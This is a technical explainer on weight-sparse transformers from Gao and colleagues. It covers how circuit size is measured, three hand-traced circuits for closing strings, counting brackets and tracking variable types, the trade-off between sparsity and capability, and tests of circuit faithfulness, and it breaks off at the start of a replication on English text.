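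(E_1 × E_2 × … × E_20)^(1/20).

For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. An ordinary average mostly reflects the largest circuits. Halving any one of the 20 circuits lowers the geometric mean by 3.4%, whatever its size.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. A circuit with few edges is quicker to inspect, but its nodes may still have no clear meaning. The count also covers only the connections inside the circuit. A node with two edges in the circuit may have dozens of others for unrelated purposes, and those other edges affect how easily someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The tasks are also simple by design, so a low count doesn't mean that the whole model is easy to understand.

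Smaller circuits can be less interpretable by other measures. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off. To test for this, Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold, and measured how much the task loss rose. The loss generally rose less in models with more nonzero weights and the same total size, even though their circuits were larger. The results were very noisy. Some nodes that failed the test still seemed understandable, including one in the bracket task whose activation had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

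The count can also be too high, because the pruning algorithm often leaves behind a few nodes that have almost no effect on the task loss. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand from the circuits they studied in detail, but doing so for every task in every model is impractical. They also note that queries and keys usually come in pairs, so each pair counts as two nodes. In hindsight, they think the two should have shared one mask.

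### Pruning nodes or pruning edges

The pruning search penalizes the number of nodes, but the main measure of circuit size is the number of edges. Every nonzero weight between the nodes left after pruning counts as an edge, even if it contributes nothing to the task. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly but chose nodes because they are computationally simpler. A model with 180,000 nodes may have several million nonzero weights, each of which would need its own mask.

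Counting every nonzero weight between kept nodes as an edge probably favours sparse models over dense ones. If a circuit keeps 100 reads and 50 neurons in one MLP layer of a dense model, it has 5,000 edges between them, even if only 60 matter. In a sparse model, most of those weights are already zero. Part of the roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size that Gao and colleagues report could therefore come from unneeded edges in the dense circuits. Counting nodes instead, as Drori does, avoids this problem but ignores how densely the nodes connect.

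In *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning*, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) pruned edges at a coarser level, learning masks for the connections between whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, instead of for single weights. They kept each component's output separate rather than adding it into one stream, so the search could cut the connection between two components without removing either. They replaced the activation passing through a cut connection with one from a deliberately altered prompt instead of an average.

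In GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that matched the full model's predictions as well as those from earlier methods, with less than half as many edges. They also recovered the known circuits exactly in two models that a program called Tracr had built from explicit instructions. In their largest test, on the 13-billion-parameter language model Code Llama-13B, they found two circuits that matched the full model's performance with more than 99.96% of the edges removed. Their edges are much coarser than those of Gao and colleagues, so the counts can't be compared directly.

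## Three circuits traced by hand

Gao and colleagues traced three of their 20 circuits by hand, because a small circuit is only useful if a person can explain it. One closes a Python string with the right quotation mark, one distinguishes nested lists from flat ones, and one tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They chose tasks that looked simple, so the other 17 circuits are probably harder to explain.

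Each circuit took about one researcher-day to trace. The researchers deleted unnecessary nodes that pruning had missed and used activation patching to check their description of each node. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a node's activation with its value from a different prompt, and saw whether the output changed as the description predicted.

The string circuit comes from one model. The bracket and variable circuits share a larger one, which OpenAI released for download.

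### Closing a string

After reading `print("Circuits`, the model should predict `")`, and after `print('Circuits` it should predict `')`. Only the opening token shows which one is right, so the model has to carry that information to the last token. OpenAI describes the circuit that does this in four steps.

1. The embedding of `('` activates residual channel 205, and the embedding of `("` activates channel 207.
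2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and neuron 863 reads channel 207. Both neurons write to the same two channels. Channel 985 is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. Channel 460 is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In attention layer 10, head 82 takes its key from the detector and its value from the classifier. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the last token.
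4. The head writes the result to channel 83. A positive value there favours `")`, and a negative value favours `')`.

As an invented example, suppose each neuron outputs 1 for its own kind of quote and 0 for everything else. The detector adds the two outputs, and the classifier subtracts the single-quote output from the double-quote output.

| Token | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | +1 |
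| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the key equals the detector, the value equals the classifier, and the query is 6. If `print("Circuits` splits into four tokens, the product of query and key is 6 at the quote and 0 at the other three tokens. The quote then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3), or about 0.99, of the attention, and the head writes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 to channel 83. For the single-quote prompt, the key and the attention are the same but the value is −1, so the head writes −0.99. If the unembedding multiplies channel 83 by 2 for `")` and by −2 for `')`, the two scores differ by about 4 and the correct token gets a probability of 0.98.

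The circuit needs the detector to locate the quote and the classifier to identify its type. If the classifier also supplied the key, the product at a single quote would be −6, and the head would attend to almost everything except the quote. With the detector alone, the head would find the quote but give the same answer for both types.

The circuit also works on long strings. In the invented example, the quote's share of the attention falls to 0.67 in a text of 200 tokens, because each of the other 199 tokens gets a little. The head's output shrinks but keeps its sign, and the correct token still gets a probability of 0.94.

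Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and 9 edges in this circuit. The nodes are two channel reads by the MLP layer, two neurons, two channel writes, two channel reads by the attention layer, a query, a key, a value and a final write. Each neuron has one incoming edge and two outgoing edges, for a total of six. The other three edges run into the key, into the value, and from the value to channel 83. The query needs no incoming edge because it is constant. The count excludes the embedding and unembedding weights, so the full path from text to prediction includes a few more weights.

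To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the pretraining text, not just the quote task. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant preserves about 82% of the query's contribution. They say they are confident that the model closes strings this way on the prompts in their task.

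### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model should close `values = [5, 3, 11` with `]` and `values = [[5, 3, 11` with `]]`. Gao and colleagues say they are reasonably confident that the model does this in three steps.

First, the model detects open brackets. The embedding of `[` writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. Head 125 in attention layer 2 adds these up in a single value channel, which is active at every open bracket. This step does not use the embedding of the last token.

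Next, the same head averages over the text. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets an equal share of the attention. If the value is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the output is

d = (number of open brackets) / (number of tokens).

The head writes d to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues describe as the depth of the list.

Finally, head 80 in attention layer 4 turns d into a yes-or-no answer. It uses d as its query and has a strong attention sink, a learned constant that lets a head attend to nothing. When the list is flat, the product of query and key is far below this constant, so the head moves almost no information. When the list is nested, the product is far above it, so the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which makes the model predict `]]`.

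Suppose the product of query and key is 100d at one token and zero at the others, and the sink's constant is 15. The head's share of attention on that token is then about 1 / (1 + e^(15 − 100d)). These invented settings give the following results.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | d | Attention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | `]]` (right) |
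| Short flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.84 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | `]` (wrong) |

The last two rows go wrong because d measures the density of open brackets, which matches the depth of the list only when the texts are of similar length. Two open brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05 and one in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the deeper list gets the lower value and no threshold on d can sort both correctly.

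### Two predictions from the bracket circuit

Knowing that the circuit takes an average, Gao and colleagues predicted two ways to fool the model, and both worked.

The first was to put an unmatched bracket before the list. When they added the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of five numbers, the model closed the list with `]]`. They give this single example but no success rate. By their description, closing brackets don't affect the count, so an earlier list that had already ended might also mislead the model, but they don't report testing this.

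The second way to make the model fail was to make a nested list very long. In a test with lists of up to about 70 elements, the unpruned model predicted `]` instead of `]]` once the list was long enough. Gao and colleagues call this context dilution. They found that the failure tracked the activation of channel 1249, which shrinks proportionally as the text gets longer, as the averaging step implies.

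These predictions are the best evidence for any of the three explanations. Pruning looks for a circuit that does well on the task's prompts, so good performance on them does not guarantee that the full model works the same way. Drori's replication on English text, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, argues that such circuits often don't reflect what the model computes. The long-list test is harder to pass by accident because it runs the full model on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

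Gao and colleagues later added that dense models of similar capability also fail on long lists, and concluded that the failure is not peculiar to weight-sparse models. This suggests that dense models may count brackets in a similar way, but a small model could also fail on long nested lists for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training. Tracing a dense model's circuit would settle the question, but circuits in dense models are much larger.

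### Simplifying the bracket circuit by hand

The three-step explanation of bracket counting covers only part of the circuit that pruning found. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in MLP layer 7. To make up for the missing parts, they then had to rescale two activations, which the pruning algorithm cannot do.

One of these activations is the value that attention layer 4 writes to channel 1079, the signal for closing a nested list. In the original circuit, the final MLP layer helps turn this signal into the final scores. Removing that layer raises the task loss, but multiplying the signal by a suitable constant makes the layer unnecessary.

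The other is the value that attention layer 2 writes to channel 1249, the average that represents depth. Layer 3 also writes to this channel, and its output closely follows layer 2's, both in the bracket task and in general code. Gao and colleagues suspect that layer 3 simply amplifies the signal. One of its heads essentially repeats the bracket-counting computation, and another copies layer 2's result. The researchers removed layer 3 from the explanation and scaled up layer 2's output instead.

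They tested both simplifications on pretraining text. If a component only passes on a stronger or weaker copy of a signal, replacing it with a linear function (a scale and a shift) should have little effect on the model's predictions.

| Component | Rise in loss when set to zero | Rise in loss when replaced by a linear function |
|---|---|---|
| Final MLP layer | 0.000269 | 0.000058 |
| Layer 3's writes to channel 1249 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |

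The linear functions removed about 78% of the damage in the first case and 83% in the second, so most of what these components contribute is redundant, at least on this kind of text.

Rescaling can make a circuit look cleaner than it is. Suppose a model spreads the depth of a list evenly over two nodes, each of which also carries unrelated information. Someone could delete one node, double the other, and get the same answers on the bracket task. The diagram would then show a single node for depth, though the model stores depth in superposition across both. Gao and colleagues warn about this and say they rescaled only where they had checked that the computation was redundant. They think the redundancy in this circuit is probably harmless.

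### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit handles code like this:

```
current = set()
for guest in guests:
    if guest.age > 17:
        print(guest.name)
current
```

The next token should be `.add`, because `current` is a set. If the first line were `current = ""`, the next token would be `+=`, which adds text to a string.

A single attention step is not enough to solve this. At the second `current`, the model could attend to the first one, but that token comes before `set()` and receives information only from earlier tokens, so it contains nothing about the variable's type. The `set()` token does show the type, but its embedding doesn't include the variable's name. Gao and colleagues believe the model uses two steps.

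1. Head 73 in attention layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name `current` onto the `set()` or `""` token.
2. Head 26 in attention layer 6 uses the name `current` as its query at the last token and as its key at the earlier one. The two match, so the head copies the type from the `set()` or `""` token to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

The first step matters when the code defines several variables. If the code also contained `total = ""`, the first step would label that empty string with the name `total`, so a query for `current` would match the `set()` token instead. This example is an inference from the two steps. The task that Gao and colleagues traced always uses the name `current`, so the circuit may not show how the model handles the harder version, in which the name varies.

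The circuit has seven attention channels. The first head uses two of them, one shared by queries and keys and one for values. The second head uses five, three for queries and keys and two for values.

Activation patching would miss the first step, which copies the variable name. Both prompts in a pair contain the same name, so swapping activations between them leaves it unchanged, and the step seems to do nothing. Mean ablation reveals the step because a node frozen at its average over general code no longer carries the name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that circuits based on activation patching scored well much more easily but were unsatisfying on inspection.

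This is the least certain of the three explanations. Gao and colleagues believe it from inspecting the circuit, which they describe as only partly interpretable, and they report no test like the two bracket predictions. One could test it by defining `current` as a set and later redefining it as a string. The set and string tokens would then both carry the name `current`, and unless something favours the more recent one, the second head would mix the two types.

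### Tracing a circuit without knowing the task

All three explanations started from a task, so the researchers knew what to look for. Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to start from individual nodes instead, learning what they stand for and following their edges to discover what the model does. This is easier if each node has few edges, so they counted every edge that touches the main parts of each circuit, including edges that the circuit doesn't use.

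| Circuit | Main parts | Edges touching them | Edges per part | Tracing it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | 10 | They are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | 47 | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a type | 7 attention channels | 100 | 14 | Possibly difficult |

Of the 41 edges to follow for the string circuit, 9 belong to it, so someone following them all would find the right ones fairly quickly. The bracket circuit is much harder to trace because there are 283 edges to follow. A simplified diagram of the circuit has only 4 edges, and even if the real number is several times higher, nearly all of the 283 lead elsewhere. The parts that Gao and colleagues removed by hand have another 1,217 edges.

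The variable circuit has more edges than the string circuit mainly because it has more parts. Its channels have only slightly more edges each, averaging 14 against 10. The string circuit also comes from a different model, so it's unclear from the table how much of the gap is due to the tasks.

### What the nodes do in ordinary code

Following edges this way also requires each node to mean roughly the same thing wherever it is active. Gao and colleagues checked this for the string circuit by looking at its nodes across the whole pretraining dataset. Layer 10's output to channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it was unusually clean, and they say only some of the circuit's nodes are exactly monosemantic.

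The nine edges of the string circuit don't fully explain this pattern. In the circuit, every opening quote produces the same key, so the head would keep attending to a quote after its string had ended. If a file contained one string of each type, the two values would roughly cancel. For channel 83 to follow the current string and return to zero afterwards, other parts of the model must contribute, for example by favouring recent tokens. The circuit explains the model's behaviour on the task's prompts better than it explains how the model handles strings in general.

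A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined the two quote neurons on a public collection of Python code. It scored each weight by how well a short rule predicted where in the text the weight mattered, with 1 as a near-perfect score. The weight from channel 207 to the double-quote neuron scored 0.99, and the weight from channel 205 to the single-quote neuron scored 0.98. But other inputs to the same neurons scored much lower, including one at 0.34 and another at 0, so even the neurons in the cleanest circuit have connections that nobody has explained.

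Another weight in the string circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. Rules that considered only the current token failed to describe it, scoring −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Rules that could look back up to eight tokens reached 0.83. So a weight can look meaningless just because the rules are too limited to describe it.

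Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) introduced the Neuronpedia viewer for the larger model, which contains the bracket and variable circuits, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The viewer includes automatically written labels for the MLP neurons and residual channels. They had to label positive and negative activations separately. For example, one neuron is most strongly positive on the keyword `for` and most strongly negative on the function `sorted`. These have no obvious connection, unlike the two signs of the classifier in the string circuit, which stand for opposite answers to the same question.

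The viewer's results also depend on the text. With ordinary Python code, the strongest activations were hard to interpret because the code contained comments, names and strings unlike anything in the model's training data. Lin and colleagues simplified the code before collecting examples, which made the activations easier to interpret. They warn that they have not fully validated the viewer. It also omits the attention channels, which perform most of the computation in both the bracket and the variable circuits.

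## How circuit size trades against capability

A model that has learned very little can have small circuits just because it does nothing complicated, so circuit sizes are hard to interpret without a measure of the model's capability. Gao and colleagues use pretraining loss for this. They compared a sparse and a dense model that predict code equally well, then varied the size and sparsity of their models to see how circuit size and loss changed.

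### A sparse and a dense model of equal capability

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues took one sparse and one dense model with the same pretraining loss and pruned both on their tasks. They used a range of target task losses, not just the standard 0.15, and averaged circuit size over the tasks at each target. The axes of their chart run from 256 to 65,536 edges and from a task loss of 0.5 down to 0.002, losses that correspond to typical probabilities of 0.61 and 0.998 for the correct token.

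At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a loss of 0.15. Lower losses required more edges, but with enough edges Gao and colleagues could make the circuits as accurate as they liked.

The two models had the same pretraining loss, and Gao and colleagues searched both for circuits with the same algorithm, which they tuned separately for each model and task. Sparse and dense models also tend to make their largest errors on the same tokens, which suggests that they have similar strengths as well as similar average loss. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random weights.

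The comparison does not control for computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable capability, so anyone with a fixed computing budget could train a much more capable dense model.

The 16-fold figure also needs careful interpretation because it compares numbers of edges, including unneeded ones. A dense circuit with four times as many neurons and four times as many channels would have 16 times as many edges between them. The number of parts a person has to understand could therefore differ by much less than 16-fold.

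Measured circuit size also depends on the extraction method. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image classifiers with most of their weights removed after training, found that circuit sizes changed with the node-freezing method, the size penalty and the final trimming. Unless the normalization layers were held fixed, circuits in the sparser classifiers could look smaller than those in dense ones. Gao and colleagues don't describe holding these layers fixed, so normalization could account for some of their 16-fold difference.

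The figure also comes from a single pair of models, trained on Python. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results on English text but raised doubts about whether the circuits show what the model really computes.

### The frontier

Gao and colleagues trained models with the same number of layers but different widths and numbers of nonzero weights. They plotted each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size, so the best models appear at the lower left. A model is on the frontier if no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

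Suppose model A has a loss of 1.2 and circuits of 600 edges, model B has a loss of 1.0 and circuits of 1,500 edges, and model C has a loss of 1.2 and circuits of 1,800 edges. A and B are both on the frontier, because A has smaller circuits and B has a lower loss. C is not on the frontier, because B has both a lower loss and smaller circuits than C.

On the actual chart, pretraining losses range from about 0.9 to 1.3 nats per token, and average circuit sizes range from about 500 to 4,000 edges. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.41 for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.3 corresponds to 0.27. The circuit sizes cannot be compared closely with those in the 16-fold comparison, because Gao and colleagues changed some settings between experiments.

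The models on the chart have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples its total parameters, because most weight matrices grow in both dimensions. The table shows the share of weights that are nonzero for each combination of nonzero and total parameter counts, using sizes that Gao and colleagues tested.

| Total parameters | 0.9M nonzero | 1.9M nonzero | 3.7M nonzero | 7.4M nonzero | 14.8M nonzero |
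|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4M | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | all | not possible |
| 29.7M | 1 in 32 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 118.8M | 1 in 128 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
| 475.1M | 1 in 512 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32 |

Moving left along a row removes nonzero weights from a model of fixed size. This makes the circuits smaller but the pretraining loss worse, so the model moves along the frontier. Moving down a column spreads the same number of nonzero weights over a wider model. This reduces both the loss and the circuit size, so the frontier shifts toward the lower left.

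OpenAI tells general readers that bigger and sparser models were more capable and had simpler circuits. This fits a move down a column, where the model grows but the number of nonzero weights stays the same, so they make up a smaller share of the total. Removing weights without making the model bigger would reduce its capability.

The share of nonzero weights alone is a poor guide to capability or circuit size. For example, about 1 in 16 weights is nonzero both in a model with 1.9 million nonzero weights out of 29.7 million and in one with 7.4 million out of 118.8 million. The larger model should predict better because it has more nonzero weights and is wider. Its circuits could be larger or smaller, since extra nonzero weights tend to enlarge circuits and extra width tends to shrink them.

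### Why width helps

With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model has fewer connections per unit. In the earlier example of an MLP matrix with 65,536 nonzero weights, each neuron reads from an average of 8 channels, and each channel feeds an average of 32 neurons. If the width doubles, the same 65,536 weights connect 4,096 channels to 16,384 neurons, so the averages fall to 4 and 16. Anyone tracing a circuit then has, on average, half as many connections to follow at each step, and the model has twice as many channels and neurons to divide its concepts among.

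Width also gives training more freedom in choosing which weights to keep. Specifying which of 16 matrix entries is nonzero takes 4 bits, and specifying which of 256 takes 8. Going from 1 nonzero weight in 16 to 1 in 256 therefore adds about 4 bits of choice for each weight kept.

The full calculation gives nearly the same answer. If k of a matrix's N entries are nonzero, there are N! / (k!(N − k)!) ways to place them. When k is much smaller than N, the base-2 logarithm of this number, divided by k, is approximately

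log₂(N/k) + 1.44.

Recording which weights are nonzero takes 5.4 bits per nonzero weight when 1 in 16 weights is nonzero, and 9.4 bits when 1 in 256 is. For a model with 7.4 million nonzero weights, the difference is about 30 million bits. Gao and colleagues give a rougher version of this relationship, in which the number of bits grows in proportion to L0 (the number of nonzero weights) times the logarithm of the total number of parameters.

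This freedom grows logarithmically with width, so each further gain takes more computation. Doubling the width adds only 2 bits per surviving weight but quadruples the total number of parameters, and the training program has to update all of them before it selects the largest.

Gao and colleagues call the larger model strictly more expressive than a smaller one with the same L0. It can in principle imitate the smaller one by leaving its extra neurons and channels unconnected, or it can use them to find a better arrangement. This helps explain why the pretraining loss falls, but it doesn't guarantee smaller circuits, because a model could use the extra freedom for more complicated computations. They found experimentally that circuits shrank as well.

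### Activation sparsity

Besides circuit size, another sign of a readable model is the quality of its individual nodes, which Gao and colleagues say seems closely related to how sparse the activations are. The residual stream is rarely exactly zero, so they measured its kurtosis instead of counting zeros. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. A channel that is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 8. If it is 1 on only a hundredth of tokens, the kurtosis is about 98.

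The kurtosis of the final residual stream rose both when the models had fewer nonzero weights and when they had more total parameters.

Gao and colleagues then kept L0 and the total number of parameters fixed and varied the share of activations that the model keeps at each node location. A little activation sparsity helped, but past a certain point the models did worse than others that had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

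A likely reason is that each layer eventually receives too little information. If a layer with 2,048 residual channels kept only 1 in 64 of them instead of the usual quarter, at most 32 could affect it at each token. When more than 32 were useful, the layer would lose some of them.

Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse weights let a model keep more of its activations nonzero without its nodes becoming polysemantic. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the charts show circuit size, which doesn't measure how many meanings a node has.

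### Longer training

Training for longer generally made the circuits larger. Like adding nonzero weights, it improves capability but reduces interpretability, and it doesn't shift the frontier between the two. Gao and colleagues found this at the amounts of training they used, so it may not hold for much shorter or longer runs.

The paper does not explain why the circuits are larger. Perhaps a model that trains for longer learns extra rules for unusual cases, and some of those rules also affect the simple tasks. Or it may learn to reuse the same neurons for more purposes.

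Whatever the cause, a circuit size is hard to judge without knowing how long the model trained. Stopping training early could make a model look more interpretable, as could removing weights. Developers also usually train larger models on more data, so a larger model would have smaller circuits only if its extra width shrank them by more than the extra training enlarged them.

### Whether nodes can be on or off

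The on-off test, which allows each node only two values, gave a result that conflicts with the trend in circuit size. If the strength of a node's activation matters, someone has to explain why it is 0.7 at one token and 2.3 at another. Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, since their activations can vary widely.

The test replaces each node's activation x with a low value ℓ or a high value r:

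- ℓ, if x < (ℓ + r)/2
- r, otherwise.

Gao and colleagues chose the two values and introduced the replacement in several steps.

1. For each node, try thresholds a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way from its smallest observed activation to its largest.
2. For each threshold, use the average activation below it as ℓ and the average above it as r. Keep the pair that reduces performance least.
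3. Start training with the activations unchanged, then gradually turn the smooth relationship between input and output into a step. A temperature t controls the change, with t = 1 leaving the activation as it is and t = 0 giving the full step.
4. Measure the task loss, averaged over the tasks.

The temperature follows t = (1 − progress)⁵, so it falls to about 0.03 halfway through training. The nodes are therefore close to on-off switches for most of the second half.

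Suppose a node's activations on six tokens are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. A threshold of 1.1 replaces the lower three with ℓ = 0.1 and the upper three with r = 2.0, and no activation changes by more than 0.2. If the activations were instead 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, a threshold of 1.0 would give ℓ = 0.4 and r = 1.6. Activations of 0 and 0.8 would then both become 0.4, and any computation that relied on the difference between them would fail.

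Some nodes in the sparse models resemble the second case. Gao and colleagues mention attention keys that grow steadily through the text, which lets a head attend more to recent tokens. Replacing such a key with two values would divide the text into an old part and a recent part, and the head could no longer favour the latest token within the recent part. The node would fail the test even though its purpose is easy to describe.

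Before the replacement, all the circuits had a task loss of 0.15, the pruning target. Afterwards, the average losses were between about 0.25 and 0.50, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 0.78 to 0.61 for the correct token. Gao and colleagues say that the replacement often works for individual tasks, but these averages suggest that the strength of the activations still matters in many circuits.

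The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights (L0), those with more total parameters generally did better on the test, which agrees with the trend in circuit size. Models with more nonzero weights also did better, which conflicts with that trend because their circuits are larger. Larger circuits might be expected to do worse, since they have more nodes to replace and each replacement can introduce an error.

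Gao and colleagues don't explain this, but there are at least two possible explanations. A circuit with few nodes may have to represent more information with each one, as the bracket circuit does when it encodes depth in the strength of a single channel. A larger circuit may also have several nodes that do similar work, so their errors partly cancel out.

Reducing the number of nonzero weights therefore shrinks the circuits, but it worsens results on the on-off test and lowers capability. Increasing width is the better-supported way to improve the models, because it lowered the pretraining loss, shrank the circuits and generally made nodes easier to reduce to two values.

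### The limit at tens of millions of weights

Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had difficulty scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, but they did not describe what went wrong. Their charts of the frontier stop at 14.8 million nonzero weights, so it is unclear whether circuits suddenly became much larger beyond that point or whether making the models wide enough took too much compute.

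The effect of width suggests why the compute needed for training could be enough to cause the problem. To have ten times as many nonzero weights with the same number of connections per neuron, a model needs ten times as many neurons and channels, and so about a hundred times as many total parameters. A model with 14.8 million nonzero weights out of 475 million would grow to 148 million out of 47.5 billion. Training computes a gradient for every entry, including the zeros.

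This calculation assumes that circuits stay small only if the number of connections per neuron stays the same, which nobody has shown. If neurons with somewhat more connections were still readable, the model could be much narrower. If larger models also learn more complicated ways of doing simple tasks, keeping the number of connections per neuron constant might not be enough to keep circuits small.

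Gao and colleagues repeated the same limit in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and no later result appears to have changed it as of October 2026.

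## Whether the extracted circuits show what the model really does

The circuit sizes in these comparisons come from pruned models, with nearly all the nodes frozen. They are informative about the original model only if the circuit works the same way there, a property researchers call faithfulness. Pruning doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because it searches for a few nodes that can do the task, and they may not do it the way the full model does.

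A faithful circuit must also reach the model's answers by the same steps. Georg Lange, discussing a related method, gives the example of two models that both multiply perfectly, one by adding x to itself y times and the other by the method children learn in school. A circuit that matches the full model on new prompts has therefore passed a useful test, but it could still work differently from the model.

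### The evidence in the original paper

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for its task, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at that node's average activation (mean ablation), and the task loss stayed at the target. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they froze only its own nodes and left the rest of the model running. The model then did very badly on the task, although the circuit is a tiny fraction of the network. Removing larger circuits hurt performance slightly more.

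The circuits' sufficiency is weak evidence that the model works the same way, because the search selected nodes that suffice for the task. Their necessity is more informative, because the search didn't optimize for it. It shows that the full model relies on at least some of the circuit's nodes, but not that it uses them the way the circuit does. Suppose the full model finds a name by attending to it, while the pruned circuit averages over the whole sentence. If both read the name through the same value channel, freezing that channel breaks both, so the test can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

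### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It treats an explanation as a set of claims about which activations a tester can swap without changing the model's behaviour.

1. If the explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, swapping one for the other should not affect performance.
2. If the explanation calls a node irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the pretraining text should not affect performance.

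In the string-closing circuit, the first condition means a tester could replace the quote-type classifier's value at one double quote with its value at a double quote from another program. The second means the tester could replace the activations of all nodes outside the circuit with activations from unrelated files.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The circuits for some tasks meet the first condition, but many fail it, as the on-off test showed. Mean ablation tests the second condition with only one value, the average. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the second condition much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

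For example, suppose a circuit puts the right token 0.5 ahead of the wrong one, and a node outside it adds either 1 or −1 to that lead, depending on something unrelated. The node's average is zero, so under mean ablation the lead is always 0.5 and the circuit is right. If the node's values are drawn at random instead, the lead is 1.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so the circuit is wrong on half the prompts. The full model might avoid these errors because another node cancels the first one. A complete explanation would have to include both nodes, but mean ablation wouldn't show that they are needed.

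Researchers had seen this gap before in a dense model. Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the two names. It did worse under causal scrubbing. Alexandre Variengien, who helped find the circuit, explained that random replacement values did more damage than averages, and that causal scrubbing tests individual paths between nodes, so a node no longer receives correct signals along routes that the explanation leaves out. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

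Causal scrubbing also tests whether a node has the right label. According to a listener's notes on a talk, Gao suggested checking a supposed "dog" feature by replacing its activation with hand-made labels for whether a dog appears in the text, and seeing whether the model still works. Looking only at the strongest activations isn't enough, because a feature for dogs on jetskis would also have a dog in all its top examples.

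### The case for mean ablation

Gao and colleagues argue that using averages reduces faithfulness only slightly. Chan and colleagues had objected that averages can put a model in states it never normally enters, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model needs. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then they should hurt performance much more often than they help. They expect unpredictable effects to make circuits look worse on average. They use the necessity test to reduce the risk from the missing variation, but acknowledge that some risk remains.

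The researchers also prefer replacing activations with their averages to activation patching, because patching can miss steps that handle information shared by both prompts in a pair, such as copying a variable's name.

The weak point is the claim that unnatural states rarely help. Pruning selects the states that help, so the claim could plausibly hold for states picked at random and still fail for the ones pruning finds. In a two-layer model with 1,024 residual channels and the same proportions as OpenAI's models, there are about 22,500 nodes and roughly 10⁹⁸ ways to choose 30 of them. Even if only one choice in a trillion trillion gave the right answers by accident, there would be about 10⁷⁴ such choices. Gradient descent can't examine them all, but it searches for small sets of nodes that give the right answers. The question is how often it finds an accidental circuit instead of a real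 one.

### A replication on English text

Jacob Drori tested this in February 2026, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori worked outside OpenAI, in Anthropic's fellowship programme. One mentor, Nick Turner, co-wrote the circuit-tracing paper by Ameisen and colleagues, which presents a rival method to weight sparsity. The other, Jeff Wu, had written a paper on sparse autoencoders with Gao, and Gao and colleagues thank him for discussions of their work.

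Drori copied the training method almost exactly and trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Drori then pruned the models on three tasks.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct token | Alternative |
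|---|---|---|---|
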